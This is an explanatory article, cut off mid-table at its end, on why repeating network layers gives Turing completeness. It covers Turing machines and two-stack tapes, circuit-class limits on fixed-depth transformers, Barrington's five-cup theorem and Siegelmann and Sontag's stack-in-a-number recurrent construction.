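# How repeating a simple layer makes neural networks Turing complete: recurrent networks, looped transformers and chain of thought

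## Turing machines, network layers and what "Turing complete" claims

A neural network is a function built from layers. Each layer multiplies a vector of numbers by a matrix of learned weights and then applies a simple nonlinear step. With a fixed number of layers, there is a fixed limit on the amount of sequential work the network does, however long the input is. Running the same layer or short stack of layers (a block) repeatedly on its own output removes that limit. If the network's memory can also grow, it can carry out any computation that a computer program can. Computer scientists call a class of systems with that ability Turing complete, after the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of what programs can compute.

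Neural networks can repeat a computation in several ways. A recurrent network uses the same weights to update a state vector at each step. A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, repeats when it generates text, because each new token (a word or piece of a word) becomes part of the input for the next. A looped transformer passes its output vectors back through the same block several times before producing an answer. Proofs of Turing completeness exist for all of these designs, dating back to the 1990s for recurrent networks, but they rely on quite different assumptions about numbers, memory and time.

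### A very small Turing machine

Alan Turing described his machines in 1936 to settle a question in logic: does some mechanical procedure decide, for every statement of first-order logic, whether it has a derivation? (None does.) The machine has a tape divided into squares with one symbol in each, a head positioned over one square, and a current state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* gives the formal definition as a finite set Q of states, a finite set Σ of symbols, a starting state, and a transition function

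δ : Q × Σ → Σ × {L, R} × Q.

A Turing machine's program is a table that lists, for each pair of current state and scanned symbol, the symbol to write, the direction to move one square, and the next state.

One of the encyclopedia's examples adds two numbers. It writes the number n as a block of n + 1 ones, so that zero also leaves a mark, and puts a single 0 between the two blocks. The symbol 0 doubles as the blank. The program has six rules:

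| State | Scanned symbol 0 | Scanned symbol 1 |
|---|---|---|
| q1 | no rule needed | write 0, go right, enter q2 |
| q2 | write 1, go right, enter q3 | write 1, go right, stay in q2 |
| q3 | write 0, go right, enter q4 | write 1, go left, stay in q3 |
| q4 | no rule needed | write 0, go right, halt |

Here is the run for 1 + 1. The name of the state stands directly to the left of the scanned square.

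| Steps taken | Tape and state |
|---|---|
| 0 | q1 1 1 0 1 1 |
| 1 | 0 q2 1 0 1 1 |
| 2 | 0 1 q2 0 1 1 |
| 3 | 0 1 1 q3 1 1 |
| 4 | 0 1 q3 1 1 1 |
| 5 | 0 q3 1 1 1 1 |
| 6 | q3 0 1 1 1 1 |
| 7 | 0 q4 1 1 1 1 |
| 8 | 0 0 halt 1 1 1 |

Three ones remain, which represent the number 2. The machine erased a one at the left end, filled the gap between the blocks, came back and erased one more. The same six rules add numbers of any size, though larger numbers need more tape and more steps.

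The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this model is idealised in two ways. The tape never runs out, and a computation may take as long as it needs. These idealisations keep the definition of "computable" from depending on the available hardware. They also mean that some computable functions can't be computed in practice, because the computation would need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply.

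### The tape as two stacks

A proof that a network can simulate a Turing machine has to represent the machine's tape, but a one-dimensional strip with a moving head is awkward to encode in a vector. Splitting the tape at the head into two stacks makes this easier. A stack allows only two operations, pushing a symbol onto the top and popping the top symbol off. One stack holds everything to the left of the head, with the nearest square on top. The other holds the scanned square and everything to its right, with the scanned square on top.

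After two steps, the addition machine's tape is 0 1 0 1 1 and the head is on the middle square. From the top down, the left stack holds 1, 0 and the right stack holds 0, 1, 1. The rule for q2 and 0 is to write 1 and move right, which means popping the 0 from the right stack and pushing a 1 onto the left. The left stack now holds 1, 1, 0 and the right stack holds 1, 1. The next rule leaves the scanned 1 in place and moves left, which means popping a 1 from the left stack and pushing it onto the right. An empty stack counts as an endless supply of blanks.

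Each move of the head therefore transfers a symbol from the top of one stack to the top of the other, so a two-stack machine can do whatever a Turing machine can. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (Cotterell, Svete and colleagues, 2024) uses this equivalence to connect Turing machines to recurrent networks. A machine with only one stack is weaker, because to reach a buried symbol it has to discard the symbols above it. Such machines recognise only the context-free languages, which include nested brackets but leave out many computable languages.

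When a Turing machine's tape is stored as two stacks, each step involves only the state and the top symbol of each stack, however long the tape has become. This makes the finite transition table easy for a network to implement. Storing two stacks of unlimited height is harder, and recurrent constructions do it by encoding each stack as a number.

### Layers, recurrent updates and transformer blocks

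A typical layer takes a vector x and returns ReLU(Wx + b), where the matrix W and the vector b hold learned weights and ReLU replaces every negative entry by zero. A recurrent network wraps a function of this kind in a loop. It keeps a state vector h and computes

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

at each step, where xₜ is the input symbol at step t and f never changes. A finite automaton, which is a Turing machine without the tape, works in the same way, and Cotterell and colleagues draw the comparison. They locate the difference in the range of possible states: an automaton has finitely many, while a vector of real or rational numbers has infinitely many possible values.

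A transformer keeps one vector for each position in the text. At the start, that vector is the sum of an embedding of the token and a positional encoding, a vector that depends on where the token stands. A transformer block then applies two operations. Attention lets each position gather information from others, and a small feed-forward network of the kind just described processes each position separately. Both operations add their result to the vector that was already there. (Real blocks also rescale the vectors, a step called layer normalisation. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, warn that the way a proof models this step can change the power of the architecture drastically.)

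Attention works through three linear maps. From the vector at each position the block computes a query q, a key k and a value v. Position i scores position j by the dot product

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d,

where d is the length of the key vectors. A weighting function turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and position i receives the weighted average of the values, passed through one more matrix. In softmax attention, the weight on position j is exp(sᵢⱼ) divided by the sum of all such exponentials, so every visible position gets some positive weight. Hard attention puts all the weight on the highest score. If several positions tie, one version of hard attention picks a single winner, such as the leftmost, and another version splits the weight equally.

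For scores of 2, 2 and 0, leftmost-hard attention gives the weights 1, 0 and 0, average-hard attention gives ½, ½ and 0, and softmax gives about 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. Multiplying the scores by ten lowers the last softmax weight to about one part in a billion, but it never reaches zero, and over a very long text many tiny weights can add up. Proofs about hard attention are easier because a lookup returns exactly the stored item, but deployed models use softmax. The survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) cites an argument that average-hard attention approximates what trained transformers do in practice, which would make the simplification more realistic than it looks.

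To generate text, a transformer uses a mask so that each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. The vector at the last position determines the next token. If F(w) is the token that the network produces after the text w, generation appends F(w) to w, applies F to the longer text, and so on. The weights stay the same while the text grows. The tokens that the model generates before its answer form a chain of thought.

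### What a completeness claim has to contain

A class of networks is Turing complete if, for every Turing machine, it contains a network that simulates that machine. The term means the same as it does for programming languages only if the proof also meets certain conditions.

The network needs a finite description, consisting of a finite list of weights, each with finitely many digits, and a fixed rule for everything else, including the positional encoding. Otherwise, a single real-valued weight with infinitely many digits could store the answer to every yes-or-no question about whole numbers, including questions that no program can answer. A network that looked up answers in those digits would not be computing them.

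The number of steps must be unbounded. Many formal models of chain of thought fix the number of generated tokens in advance as a function f(n) of the input length n. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that simulating arbitrary Turing machines instead requires generation to continue until a special accepting token appears, which may never happen.

Memory must be able to grow as well. Suppose everything that changes while the network runs fits into B bits. Then the network has at most 2ᴮ different configurations. Once it has read its input it runs deterministically, so within 2ᴮ steps it either stops or returns to an earlier configuration and repeats the same cycle forever. Such a network is a finite automaton. A thousand numbers of 16 bits each give 2 to the power 16,000 configurations, too many to ever exhaust, but the network still cannot add two numbers that are too long for its memory. A laptop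 is also a finite automaton. People call programming languages Turing complete because the definition of the language sets no limit on memory, and proofs about networks also set no limit on memory. A recurrent network stores the extra memory in more digits of its state, while a transformer that generates text stores it in more tokens.

A completeness proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Strobl and colleagues treat expressive power only as a prerequisite for learning. Completeness can also limit what we can predict about a network. No program can decide, for every Turing machine, whether it will ever print a given symbol. So if a known procedure turns each machine into a network that simulates it, no program can decide, for every such network, whether it will ever generate a given token.

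### Which network simulates which machine

The phrase "networks of this type can simulate any Turing machine" is ambiguous, and much of the confusion about these results comes from the order in which one picks the machine, the network and the input. The phrase has three readings:

- *Machine by machine.* For every Turing machine M there is a network that simulates M on every input. The rules of M are in the weights.
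- *Universal.* There is one network that, given a description of M together with an input for M, simulates M on that input. The rules of M are in the text that the network receives.
- *Length by length.* For every machine M and every input length n there is a network that gives M's answer on inputs of length n. A longer input may need a different network.

The machine-by-machine and universal readings are closely related because Turing built a universal machine. Its tape has two regions. One holds the rule table of another machine, written as a string of letters, and the other holds that machine's successive configurations, like the rows in the run above. The universal machine takes the state and scanned symbol from the latest configuration, compares them with one rule after another until it finds a match, and copies out the next configuration with the rule's change made. This only requires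 finding, comparing, copying and erasing symbols. Since the universal machine is itself a Turing machine, a machine-by-machine proof applies to it and produces a universal network. Conversely, fixing the program part of a universal network's input gives a simulator for one machine.

As statements about what exists, then, the two claims are equivalent. A universal network needs more computation, because it has to search a rule table at every simulated step, while a network made for one machine has its rules built in. The universal network corresponds to a frozen language model that takes its task from the prompt, and the single-machine network corresponds to a model trained for one task.

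The length-by-length reading is a weaker claim. Strobl and colleagues separate constructions in which only the positional encoding depends on n from those in which the weights depend on n, and from those in which even the number of weights does. Some published transformers that evaluate arithmetic expressions have length-dependent weights, so learning them from data would require learning a new transformer for each maximum length. If nothing restricts how the networks for different lengths relate to each other, a family of networks can even "solve" a problem that no program solves. For example, there are sets of whole numbers for which no program can decide whether a given n belongs. If n is written as a string of n ones, each length has only one input, and the right answer is a single bit. A network for length n that simply outputs that bit is correct, so a suitable family of networks exists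 for every such set, although nobody could write the family down.

A uniformity condition fixes this by requiring that a single program, with tight limits on its own resources, can produce the network for length n when given n. This restores a finite description, because the program describes the whole family of networks.

### Circuits, depth and the classes inside P

Complexity theorists faced this problem long before transformers, because a Boolean circuit has a fixed number of input wires. A circuit is a network without cycles whose gates each compute a simple function of bits, such as AND, OR or NOT. A circuit's size is how many gates it has, and its depth is how many of them lie on the longest route from any input wire to the output. Gates that do not depend on each other can work at the same time, so depth measures serial depth, the longest chain of operations where each needs the previous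 result.

The depth a circuit needs to solve a problem depends on its gates. For example, gates with two inputs can compute whether a string of n bits contains an odd number of ones in about log₂ n rounds, by combining the bits in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on. Threshold gates, which can take any number of inputs and output 1 when enough of them are 1, need only a constant number of rounds. The first round computes Tₖ for every k from 1 to n, where Tₖ is 1 if the string contains at least k ones and 0 otherwise. If the string contains exactly c ones, then T₁ to T_c are 1 and the rest are 0, so the alternating sum T₁ − T₂ + T₃ − … is 1 when c is odd and 0 when c is even. One more threshold gate computes the answer from this sum.

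For other problems, nobody knows such a shortcut. One example is deciding whether five cups in a row return to their original order after a list of n rearrangements, each a permutation of the five places. A recurrent update only has to store the current arrangement, which is one of 120, but it takes n steps in sequence. A circuit can compose neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then compose the results in pairs, and so on. This takes ten rounds for 1,024 rearrangements, and the number of rounds still grows as the list gets longer.

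The table lists the classes used in results about networks. "Polynomial" means bounded by some fixed power of n, and "logarithmic" means bounded by a constant times log n. The examples come from Strobl and colleagues, except the one for NL, which is the usual textbook example.

| Class | What it permits | Example problem |
|---|---|---|
| TC0 | Circuits of constant depth and polynomial size with threshold (majority) gates | Multiply two integers |
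| NC1 | Circuits of logarithmic depth whose gates have at most two inputs | Decide whether n rearrangements of five cups restore the original order |
| L | A Turing machine with a read-only input and a logarithmic amount of work tape | Decide whether a path connects two points in an undirected graph |
| NL | The same machine, which may also guess, and accepts if some sequence of guesses succeeds | Decide whether a path leads from one point to another along one-way edges |
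| P | A Turing machine that takes a polynomial number of steps | Given a context-free grammar and a string, decide whether the grammar generates the string |

With a suitable uniformity condition on the circuits, each class contains the one above it in the table:

TC0 ⊆ NC1 ⊆ L ⊆ NL ⊆ P.

A circuit of two-input gates with logarithmic depth can count how many of its inputs are 1, so it can replace a threshold gate. A machine with logarithmic memory can evaluate an NC1 circuit by walking through it and storing only the current path, which takes a few bits per level. A machine that is allowed to guess can also run without guessing, so it can do anything an ordinary machine with the same memory can. A machine with logarithmic memory has only polynomially many configurations for a given input, by the same kind of count as for the network with B bits, so a polynomial-time program can search through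 all of them.

No one has proved that any of these four inclusions is strict. Most researchers believe that TC0 is smaller than NC1 and that L is smaller than P, but Kolaitis and Sengupta, writing in August 2026, list even whether TC0 equals P as an open question. AC0, the class of constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits without majority gates, is known to be strictly smaller than TC0 because its circuits cannot compute the majority of their inputs. Uniform TC0 circuits are also known to be unable to compute the permanent of a matrix, a relative of the determinant, but nobody expects the permanent to lie in P either.

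Transformers with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision recognise only languages in TC0 when they answer without intermediate tokens. The cup problem is complete for NC1, which means that every problem in NC1 reduces to it by a very simple translation. If a constant-depth threshold circuit of polynomial size could solve it, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class. So if TC0 and NC1 differ, as is conjectured but not proved, such a transformer cannot follow five cups through an arbitrarily long list of rearrangements.

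## What a network with a fixed number of layers cannot compute

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved the TC0 limit for transformers with a fixed number of layers. For each input length n, they translate the network into a threshold circuit whose depth does not depend on n. Their main assumption is that the vector at each position fits into c log₂ n bits, for some constant c. That is enough to store pointers to a few other positions, but not a copy of the whole input.

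### From attention to threshold gates

Most of the translation is table lookup. A function with c log₂ n input bits has only 2^(c log₂ n) = n^c possible inputs, so a circuit can use one AND gate for each. For each output bit, an OR gate combines the outputs of the AND gates for the inputs on which that bit should be 1. With a first row of NOT gates, the circuit has depth three and polynomial size. This works for any function of that many bits, including a product, an exponential, a division, or an entire feed-forward network. For n = 1,000 and c = 2, the table has a million rows. If a vector held n bits, the table would need 2ⁿ rows, so this step depends on the limit on precision.

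A lookup table can't handle the attention average, which adds one term for every position and so has too many input bits, so the circuit needs threshold gates. To add 1,000 binary numbers, it counts the ones in every column at the same time. Each count has at most ten bits, and grouping the bits by their place within each count gives ten numbers with the same sum as the original thousand. A constant-depth circuit can add that few numbers directly. Floating-point numbers can have different exponents, so Merrill and Sabharwal shift them all to a common scale, add the resulting integers exactly, and cut the sum back to c log₂ n bits.

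One transformer layer then consists of five pieces, and the circuit computes each piece for all positions in parallel:

1. A table of depth 3 turns each query and key into an unnormalised attention weight.
2. An adding circuit of some constant depth a sums the weights.
3. A table of depth 3 divides each weight by that sum and multiplies it by the value vector.
4. An adding circuit of depth a sums the results.
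5. A table of depth 3 applies the feed-forward network and adds the old vector.

Each layer adds 9 + 2a to the circuit's depth and the embedding adds 3, so a network of k layers becomes a circuit of depth 3 + (9 + 2a)k. For a hundred layers, the depth is 903 + 200a whether the text has a thousand tokens or a billion, though a longer text needs a larger circuit.

The circuits also meet the uniformity condition, because a program using only a logarithmic amount of memory can print the circuit for any given n. An earlier bound in *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* (2021) lacked this condition and covered only attention that averages over ties. *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) later tightened the uniformity condition and loosened the limit on precision. A network with a fixed number of layers stays in TC0 even if its softmax attention uses a polynomial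 number of bits.

Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that any architecture as parallel as the transformer will face similar limits. They also stress that their negative results concern large input lengths n, so a network may still solve every instance of a hard problem up to the longest text it will receive.

### Attention that copies from a single position

If each attention head copies the vector of one position, the circuit doesn't need threshold gates because it has no sums to compute. Hao, Angluin and Frank (2022) proved in *Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers* that such transformers recognise only languages in AC0, the class whose constant-depth circuits have no threshold gates.

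Their proof makes no assumption about precision. Each position starts with its token, its own number and the text length n. In each layer it keeps its vector and receives, through each head, a copy of one other vector. After k layers with H heads, its vector can depend on at most (H + 1)^k of those starting triples, whatever functions the layers apply. With two heads and three layers, the limit is 27 triples. If the alphabet has 30 symbols, each triple takes 25 bits for a text of 1,000 tokens, which gives 675 bits in total. For a million tokens the total is only 1,215 bits. Because the total grows only logarithmically with n, the lookup tables are again polynomial in size. To find the position a head attends to, the circuit compares every pair of scores at once, marks the positions whose scores no other position exceeds, and keeps the leftmost mark.

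AC0 circuits provably cannot compute majority or parity (whether the number of ones is even). Hao and colleagues extend the result to balanced brackets. If you add n opening brackets before a string of n brackets and n closing brackets after it, the longer string is balanced exactly when the original has as many opening as closing brackets. AC0 circuits cannot check whether those numbers are equal. Recognizing palindromes, however, takes only two layers. The first compares each symbol with the one at the mirrored position, and the second checks for a mismatch.

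The AC0 bound does not apply to hard attention that averages over ties. A head that gives all positions the same score returns the fraction of ones, and comparing that fraction with one half decides majority. The bit count in the proof no longer holds because an average over an arbitrary set of positions can take exponentially many values.

### Five cups and Barrington's theorem

The cup problem is complete for NC1 because of a theorem David Barrington proved in 1986. The theorem shows how to convert any circuit of depth D, built from NOT gates and two-input AND and OR gates, into an equivalent list of at most 4^D instructions. Each instruction reads one input bit and applies one of two permutations to five objects, depending on that bit. Together, the instructions return every object to its original place if the circuit outputs 0, and move the objects round one particular cycle of length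 five if it outputs 1.

The proof rests on a trick for computing AND. Let A move the cup in place 1 to place 2, and so on up to 5, whose cup goes to place 1. Let B move cups from 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 4, 4 to 2 and 2 to 1. Now perform A, then B, then undo A, then undo B:

| Cup starts in place | After A | After B | After undoing A | After undoing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
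| 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

The result is another cycle of length five: 1 to 3, 3 to 2, 2 to 5, 5 to 4, 4 to 1. Suppose the instructions that do and undo A take effect only if a bit x is 1, and those that do and undo B take effect only if a bit y is 1. If x is 0, only B and its undoing remain, so every cup ends up where it started. The same holds for A if y is 0. The cups therefore end up out of place exactly when x AND y is 1.

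For a larger circuit, the lists for the two smaller circuits that feed the gate replace the instructions "A if x" and "B if y". Relabeling the places turns any cycle of length five into any other, so the same construction works at every level. NOT adds no instructions, because one more fixed permutation, merged into the last instruction, swaps the two outcomes. OR can be built from AND and NOT. Each level of gates makes the list at most four times as long, so a circuit of depth c log₂ n yields at most n^(2c) instructions.

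Suppose that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision could follow five cups through lists of every length. The translation in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* would turn it into a constant-depth threshold circuit. Any problem in NC1 could then be solved in constant depth by writing out Barrington's list, which takes no depth because each instruction depends on a single bit, and feeding it to that circuit. The list has polynomial length, so the circuit has polynomial size, and TC0 would equal NC1. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) states the result for transformers and allows the width to grow polynomially as well. A transformer can avoid this limit if its number of layers or loops grows like log n, or if it writes down the order of the cups after every step.

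### Graphs and linear equations

Directed connectivity, the path problem with one-way edges, is complete for NL, so a fixed-depth solution would make TC0 equal NL. Undirected connectivity is complete for L, so a fixed-depth solution to it would make TC0 equal L. Merrill and Sabharwal also show that anything a fixed-depth transformer with logarithmic precision computes is no harder than undirected connectivity.

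They also call linear equalities, the task of finding x such that Ax = b, complete for P, but the P-complete problem also requires that no entry of x be negative, which makes it a form of linear programming. Plain systems of linear equations have fast parallel algorithms, with a depth of about (log n)², and nobody expects them to be complete for P.

Solving plain linear systems is still at least as hard as directed connectivity. Copying a graph once for each step of a route removes its cycles, so it is enough to consider graphs without cycles. Let x_v be the number of routes from the start to the point v. This number is 1 at the start, and at every other point it is the sum of the values at the points with an edge into it. These equations, together with the equation that x is 0 at the target, have a solution exactly when no route reaches the target. A fixed-depth transformer that solved all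 linear systems would therefore also imply that TC0 equals NL.

### Which limits are proved

| Task | Network that cannot do it, with a fixed number of layers | Unproved assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Parity, majority, balanced brackets | Hard attention on a single position, or softmax attention with constant precision | None |
| Permanent of a matrix | Softmax attention, logarithmic precision | None |
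| Composing permutations of five objects | Softmax attention, logarithmic precision | TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Undirected connectivity | Softmax attention, logarithmic precision | TC0 ≠ L |
| Directed connectivity, linear equations | Softmax attention, logarithmic precision | TC0 ≠ NL |
| Linear equations with no negative unknowns | Softmax attention, logarithmic precision | TC0 ≠ P |

Since NC1 lies inside L, NL and P, a proof that TC0 ≠ NC1 would make every conditional row unconditional. The row for the permanent already depends on no conjecture, because Chiang's version of the bound uses more tightly uniform circuits, and the known lower bound for the permanent applies to circuits that uniform.

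Some unconditional results count how much information attention can carry instead of using circuit classes. In *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024) studied a single layer given a prompt that lists two functions f and g on n objects and asks for f(g(x)). The positions that list f have no information about g(x), so they would have to pass on nearly all of f, which takes n log₂ n bits. A layer with H heads, vectors of length d and p bits per number fails if H(d + 1)p is smaller than that. With 32 heads, vectors of length 4,096 and 16-bit numbers, the layer fails at about 124,000 objects and above.

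Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved the first such bound for several layers. The task is to apply k functions in sequence. The prompt lists them in reverse order, so under a causal mask the positions that describe a function cannot attend to the value it will receive. A transformer with k layers needs a width that grows as a power of the prompt length n, while one with k + 1 layers needs far fewer parameters. The proof depends on the mask. Without it, about log k layers are enough, and Chen and colleagues explain that a comparable bound for unmasked transformers would be a breakthrough in circuit theory.

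However, the theorem does not constrain practical networks at realistic input lengths. It only rules out networks whose number of heads, head dimension and precision multiply to at most n^(2^(−4k)), where n is the input length and k is the number of layers. For two layers and a million tokens, that limit is about 1.06.

According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, as of August 2026, the AC0 upper bound for attention on a single position is not tight, because some AC0 languages cannot be recognized by any such transformer. They report that the bounds for softmax attention are essentially tight if the width may grow polynomially with n, since transformers can then recognize all of AC0 with constant precision and all of TC0 with logarithmic precision. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) finds the same two classes for transformers that receive polynomially many blank tokens as extra workspace.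 In both settings, more width or precision only adds storage for intermediate values, and a transformer with a constant number of layers cannot recognize anything outside TC0.

### Sequential tasks with shallow solutions

Liu and colleagues show that a fixed number of layers is enough to simulate a large class of finite automata, even though an automaton updates its state after each symbol. For example, suppose a lamp has on, off and toggle buttons. A transformer with two blocks can find the lamp's state after any number of presses. In the first block, each position averages over all presses so far and works out whether the number of toggles is odd or even. In the second, it looks up the most recent press of on or off and reads the parity stored there. If the parity has changed since then, the lamp is in the opposite state to the one that button set.

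Using a decomposition that Krohn and Rhodes published in 1965, Liu and colleagues build constant-depth solutions from two parts, counting modulo some number and remembering the latest reset. Their construction works for every automaton that contains no "non-solvable" group of permutations. This includes the game with four cups, because repeatedly combining permutations of four objects by the do-and-undo trick leaves only the permutation that moves nothing after three rounds. With five objects the trick can go on forever, so the five-cup game has no constant-depth solution unless TC0 equals NC1. For the remaining automata, composing neighbouring steps in pairs still gives logarithmic depth.

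In these shortcuts, the part that reduces a count to odd or even needs more neurons for longer inputs, unless the network has periodic activation functions. The theorem therefore provides a network for each input length, not one network for all lengths.

Training can find shallow solutions too. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 symbols. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new sequences of that length, even for permutations of five objects. This is consistent with Barrington's theorem, because composing 100 permutations in pairs takes only seven rounds.

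A failure in training does not prove that a network has too few layers, either. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained four-layer transformers on up to 65,536 examples per task. The networks failed at directed and undirected connectivity, in line with the conjectures, but they also failed at parity, which a single layer can compute. They did not even fit their training data on parity, which points to a problem with optimisation. By contrast, Liu and colleagues had used up to a million fresh sequences and supplied the correct state after every symbol.

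Even the successful networks failed on longer inputs. On parity, errors rose for numbers of ones that had been rare in training, as expected of a network that counts the ones and then looks up whether the count is odd. A recurrent network trained on the same task only had to update one bit at each step, and it was perfectly accurate at every length tested.

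## How a recurrent network simulates a Turing machine

The recurrent network that solved parity at every length only had to store one bit. To simulate a Turing machine, a network with a fixed number of neurons has to store a tape of any length. Whether it can depends on the values its neurons can take.

### Threshold neurons and Pollack's network

Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts modelled neurons as switches in 1943. A threshold neuron outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a fixed threshold, and 0 otherwise. With two inputs of weight 1, a threshold of 2 gives AND and a threshold of 1 gives OR. A single input of weight −1 with a threshold of 0 gives NOT. These gates are enough to build the transition table of any finite automaton. *Foundations of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Siegelmann, 1993) traces this result to McCulloch and Pitts and to Stephen Kleene's 1956 work. Marvin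 Minsky's 1967 textbook also gives the construction.

A network of N threshold neurons can't do more than simulate a finite automaton, because it has only 2ᴺ possible states. Siegelmann (1996), in *Recurrent Neural Networks and Finite Automata*, proved that networks with other activation functions can also simulate any finite automaton, if the function approaches two different limits as its input goes to −∞ and +∞. To go beyond finite automata, a network needs either a supply of new neurons during the computation, as in some work on cellular automata, or neurons that each store more than one bit.

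Jordan Pollack took the second route in his doctoral thesis of 1987. His universal network, which he called a "neuring machine", has a finite number of neurons of two kinds. Threshold neurons hold the machine's state, while linear neurons hold numbers of unlimited precision that encode the tape. The network also multiplies activations with each other, which makes it easy to select an operation. If a control bit c is 1 when the machine should pop a stack and 0 when it should leave the stack alone, the new value is

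c · (popped stack) + (1 − c) · (old stack).

Pollack conjectured that a universal network needs such products, and according to Siegelmann, neural network researchers assumed he was right. *Turing Computability with Neural Nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1991) refuted the conjecture with a network whose neurons only add their weighted inputs and then apply the same continuous activation function. *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1992) gave a much faster and smaller construction.

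### A stack in a single number

The activation function clips a number to the range from 0 to 1:

σ(x) = min(1, max(0, x)).

Negative inputs become 0, inputs above 1 become 1, and everything in between stays the same.

At each step, the network computes x⁺ = σ(Ax + Bu + c), where x is the vector of activations, u is the input, x⁺ is the next vector of activations, and A, B and c contain fixed rational numbers. Since σ(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), a ReLU network can do the same computation by using a pair of ReLU neurons in place of each clipped neuron.

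The proof starts from a two-stack machine and stores each stack as a fraction q in base 4. The symbol 0 becomes the digit 1, the symbol 1 becomes the digit 3, and the top of the stack is the first digit after the point. An empty stack is q = 0. For example, a stack with 1 on top and 0 below it is 0.31 in base 4, which is 3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16.

In the formulas below, I is the symbol on top of the stack, or the new symbol in the case of a push.

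| Operation | Formula | Result for the stack 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Read the top | σ(4q − 2) | σ(5/4) = 1 |
| Test whether the stack holds anything | σ(4q) | σ(13/4) = 1 |
| Pop | 4q − 2I − 1 | 1/4, the stack 0 |
| Push 0 | q/4 + I/2 + 1/4 | 29/64, the stack 0, 1, 0 |
| Push 1 | q/4 + I/2 + 1/4 | 61/64, the stack 1, 1, 0 |

A push divides q by 4, which moves every digit one place to the right, then adds the new digit in the freed place. A pop multiplies q by 4, which moves the top digit in front of the point, then subtracts that digit. The test for an empty stack is necessary because the network reads 0 both when the stack is empty and when 0 is on top.

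The network can read the top symbol in a single step because of the gap between the digits 1 and 3. If the top symbol is 0, q is at least 1/4 but less than 1/2, since even an endless row of 3s after the first digit would add only 1/4. If the top symbol is 1, q is at least 3/4. The function σ(4q − 2) is 0 up to q = 1/2 and 1 from q = 3/4, and q never lies between those values, so the function gives the top symbol.

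Ordinary binary fractions have no such gap. A stack holding a single 1 would be encoded as 1/2, and a stack with a 0 on top of twenty 1s would fall short of 1/2 by less than one two-millionth. A clipped linear function would need a slope of about two million to separate them, and taller stacks would need steeper slopes. Binary fractions also cannot distinguish an empty stack from a stack of zeros. A threshold neuron could compare q with 1/2 exactly, but Siegelmann considers it unreasonable to assume that a physical device can separate values that are arbitrarily close, so she uses continuous functions. The gap makes the top symbol easy to read, but q still gains two bits with every symbol.

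According to *Universal neural field computation* (2013), Moore had already used this kind of code, which stores a tape in the digits of two numbers, to show that certain piecewise-linear maps of the plane are equivalent to Turing machines. Siegelmann and Sontag added a way to run such a map on identical neurons without multiplying the neurons' values together.

### Selecting an operation without multiplication

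Suppose that c is a bit and q is a number between 0 and 1. Then

c · q = σ(q + c − 1).

If c is 1, the clip returns q unchanged. If c is 0, the sum is at most 0, so the clip returns 0. The negative input silences the neuron unless the control bit cancels that input. Similarly, the product of k bits equals σ(b₁ + … + b_k − k + 1), which is 1 only if all the bits are 1.

Siegelmann and Sontag illustrate the trick with a stack that the machine either pops or leaves alone. The update is

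q⁺ = σ(σ(4q − 2I + 3c − 4) + σ(q − c)).

For q = 13/16 and I = 1, setting c = 1 gives σ(1/4) + σ(−3/16) = 1/4, which encodes the popped stack. Setting c = 0 gives σ(−11/4) + σ(13/16) = 13/16, which encodes the original stack.

The control unit uses the same identity. Each state of the machine has its own neuron, which is 1 when the machine is in that state and 0 otherwise. (The initial state is an exception, since the network represents it by setting all state neurons to 0.) In the addition machine described earlier, two rules lead to state q3. The machine enters it from q2 on scanning a 0, and stays in it on scanning a 1. Write x₂ and x₃ for the neurons of q2 and q3, and a for the scanned symbol. The next value of x₃ is

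x₂(1 − a) + x₃a = x₂ − σ(x₂ + a − 1) + σ(x₃ + a − 1),

which is a weighted sum of clipped sums. Any rule table has such a form, because every function of a few bits is a polynomial in those bits, and each term of the polynomial is a product of bits.

After two steps of adding 1 + 1, the left stack holds 1, 0, which is 13/16, and the right stack holds 0, 1, 1, which is 31/64. The next rule pushes a 1 onto the left stack and pops the right one. The network calculates all four possible results for the left stack, each with its own selection bit g:

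| Candidate for the left stack | Value | g | σ(value + g − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave unchanged | 13/16 | 0 | 0 |
| Push 0 | 29/64 | 0 | 0 |
| Push 1 | 61/64 | 1 | 61/64 |
| Pop | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

The last column sums to the new left stack value, 61/64, which encodes 1, 1, 0. For the right stack, the selection bit for popping is 1, so the new value is 4 · 31/64 − 1 = 15/16, which encodes 1, 1. The next rule moves a 1 from the left stack back to the right. The left stack returns to 13/16, and the right stack becomes 15/64 + 3/4 = 63/64, which encodes 1, 1, 1.

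### One machine step in four updates

The selection bits depend on the state and on the stack readings, and the network has to compute the readings first. Siegelmann and Sontag therefore divide the work among four levels of neurons, with the output of the last one feeding back into the first. In the order in which they work, the levels do the following for a machine with s state neurons:

| What the level computes | Neurons | Neurons for s = 84 |
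|---|---|---|
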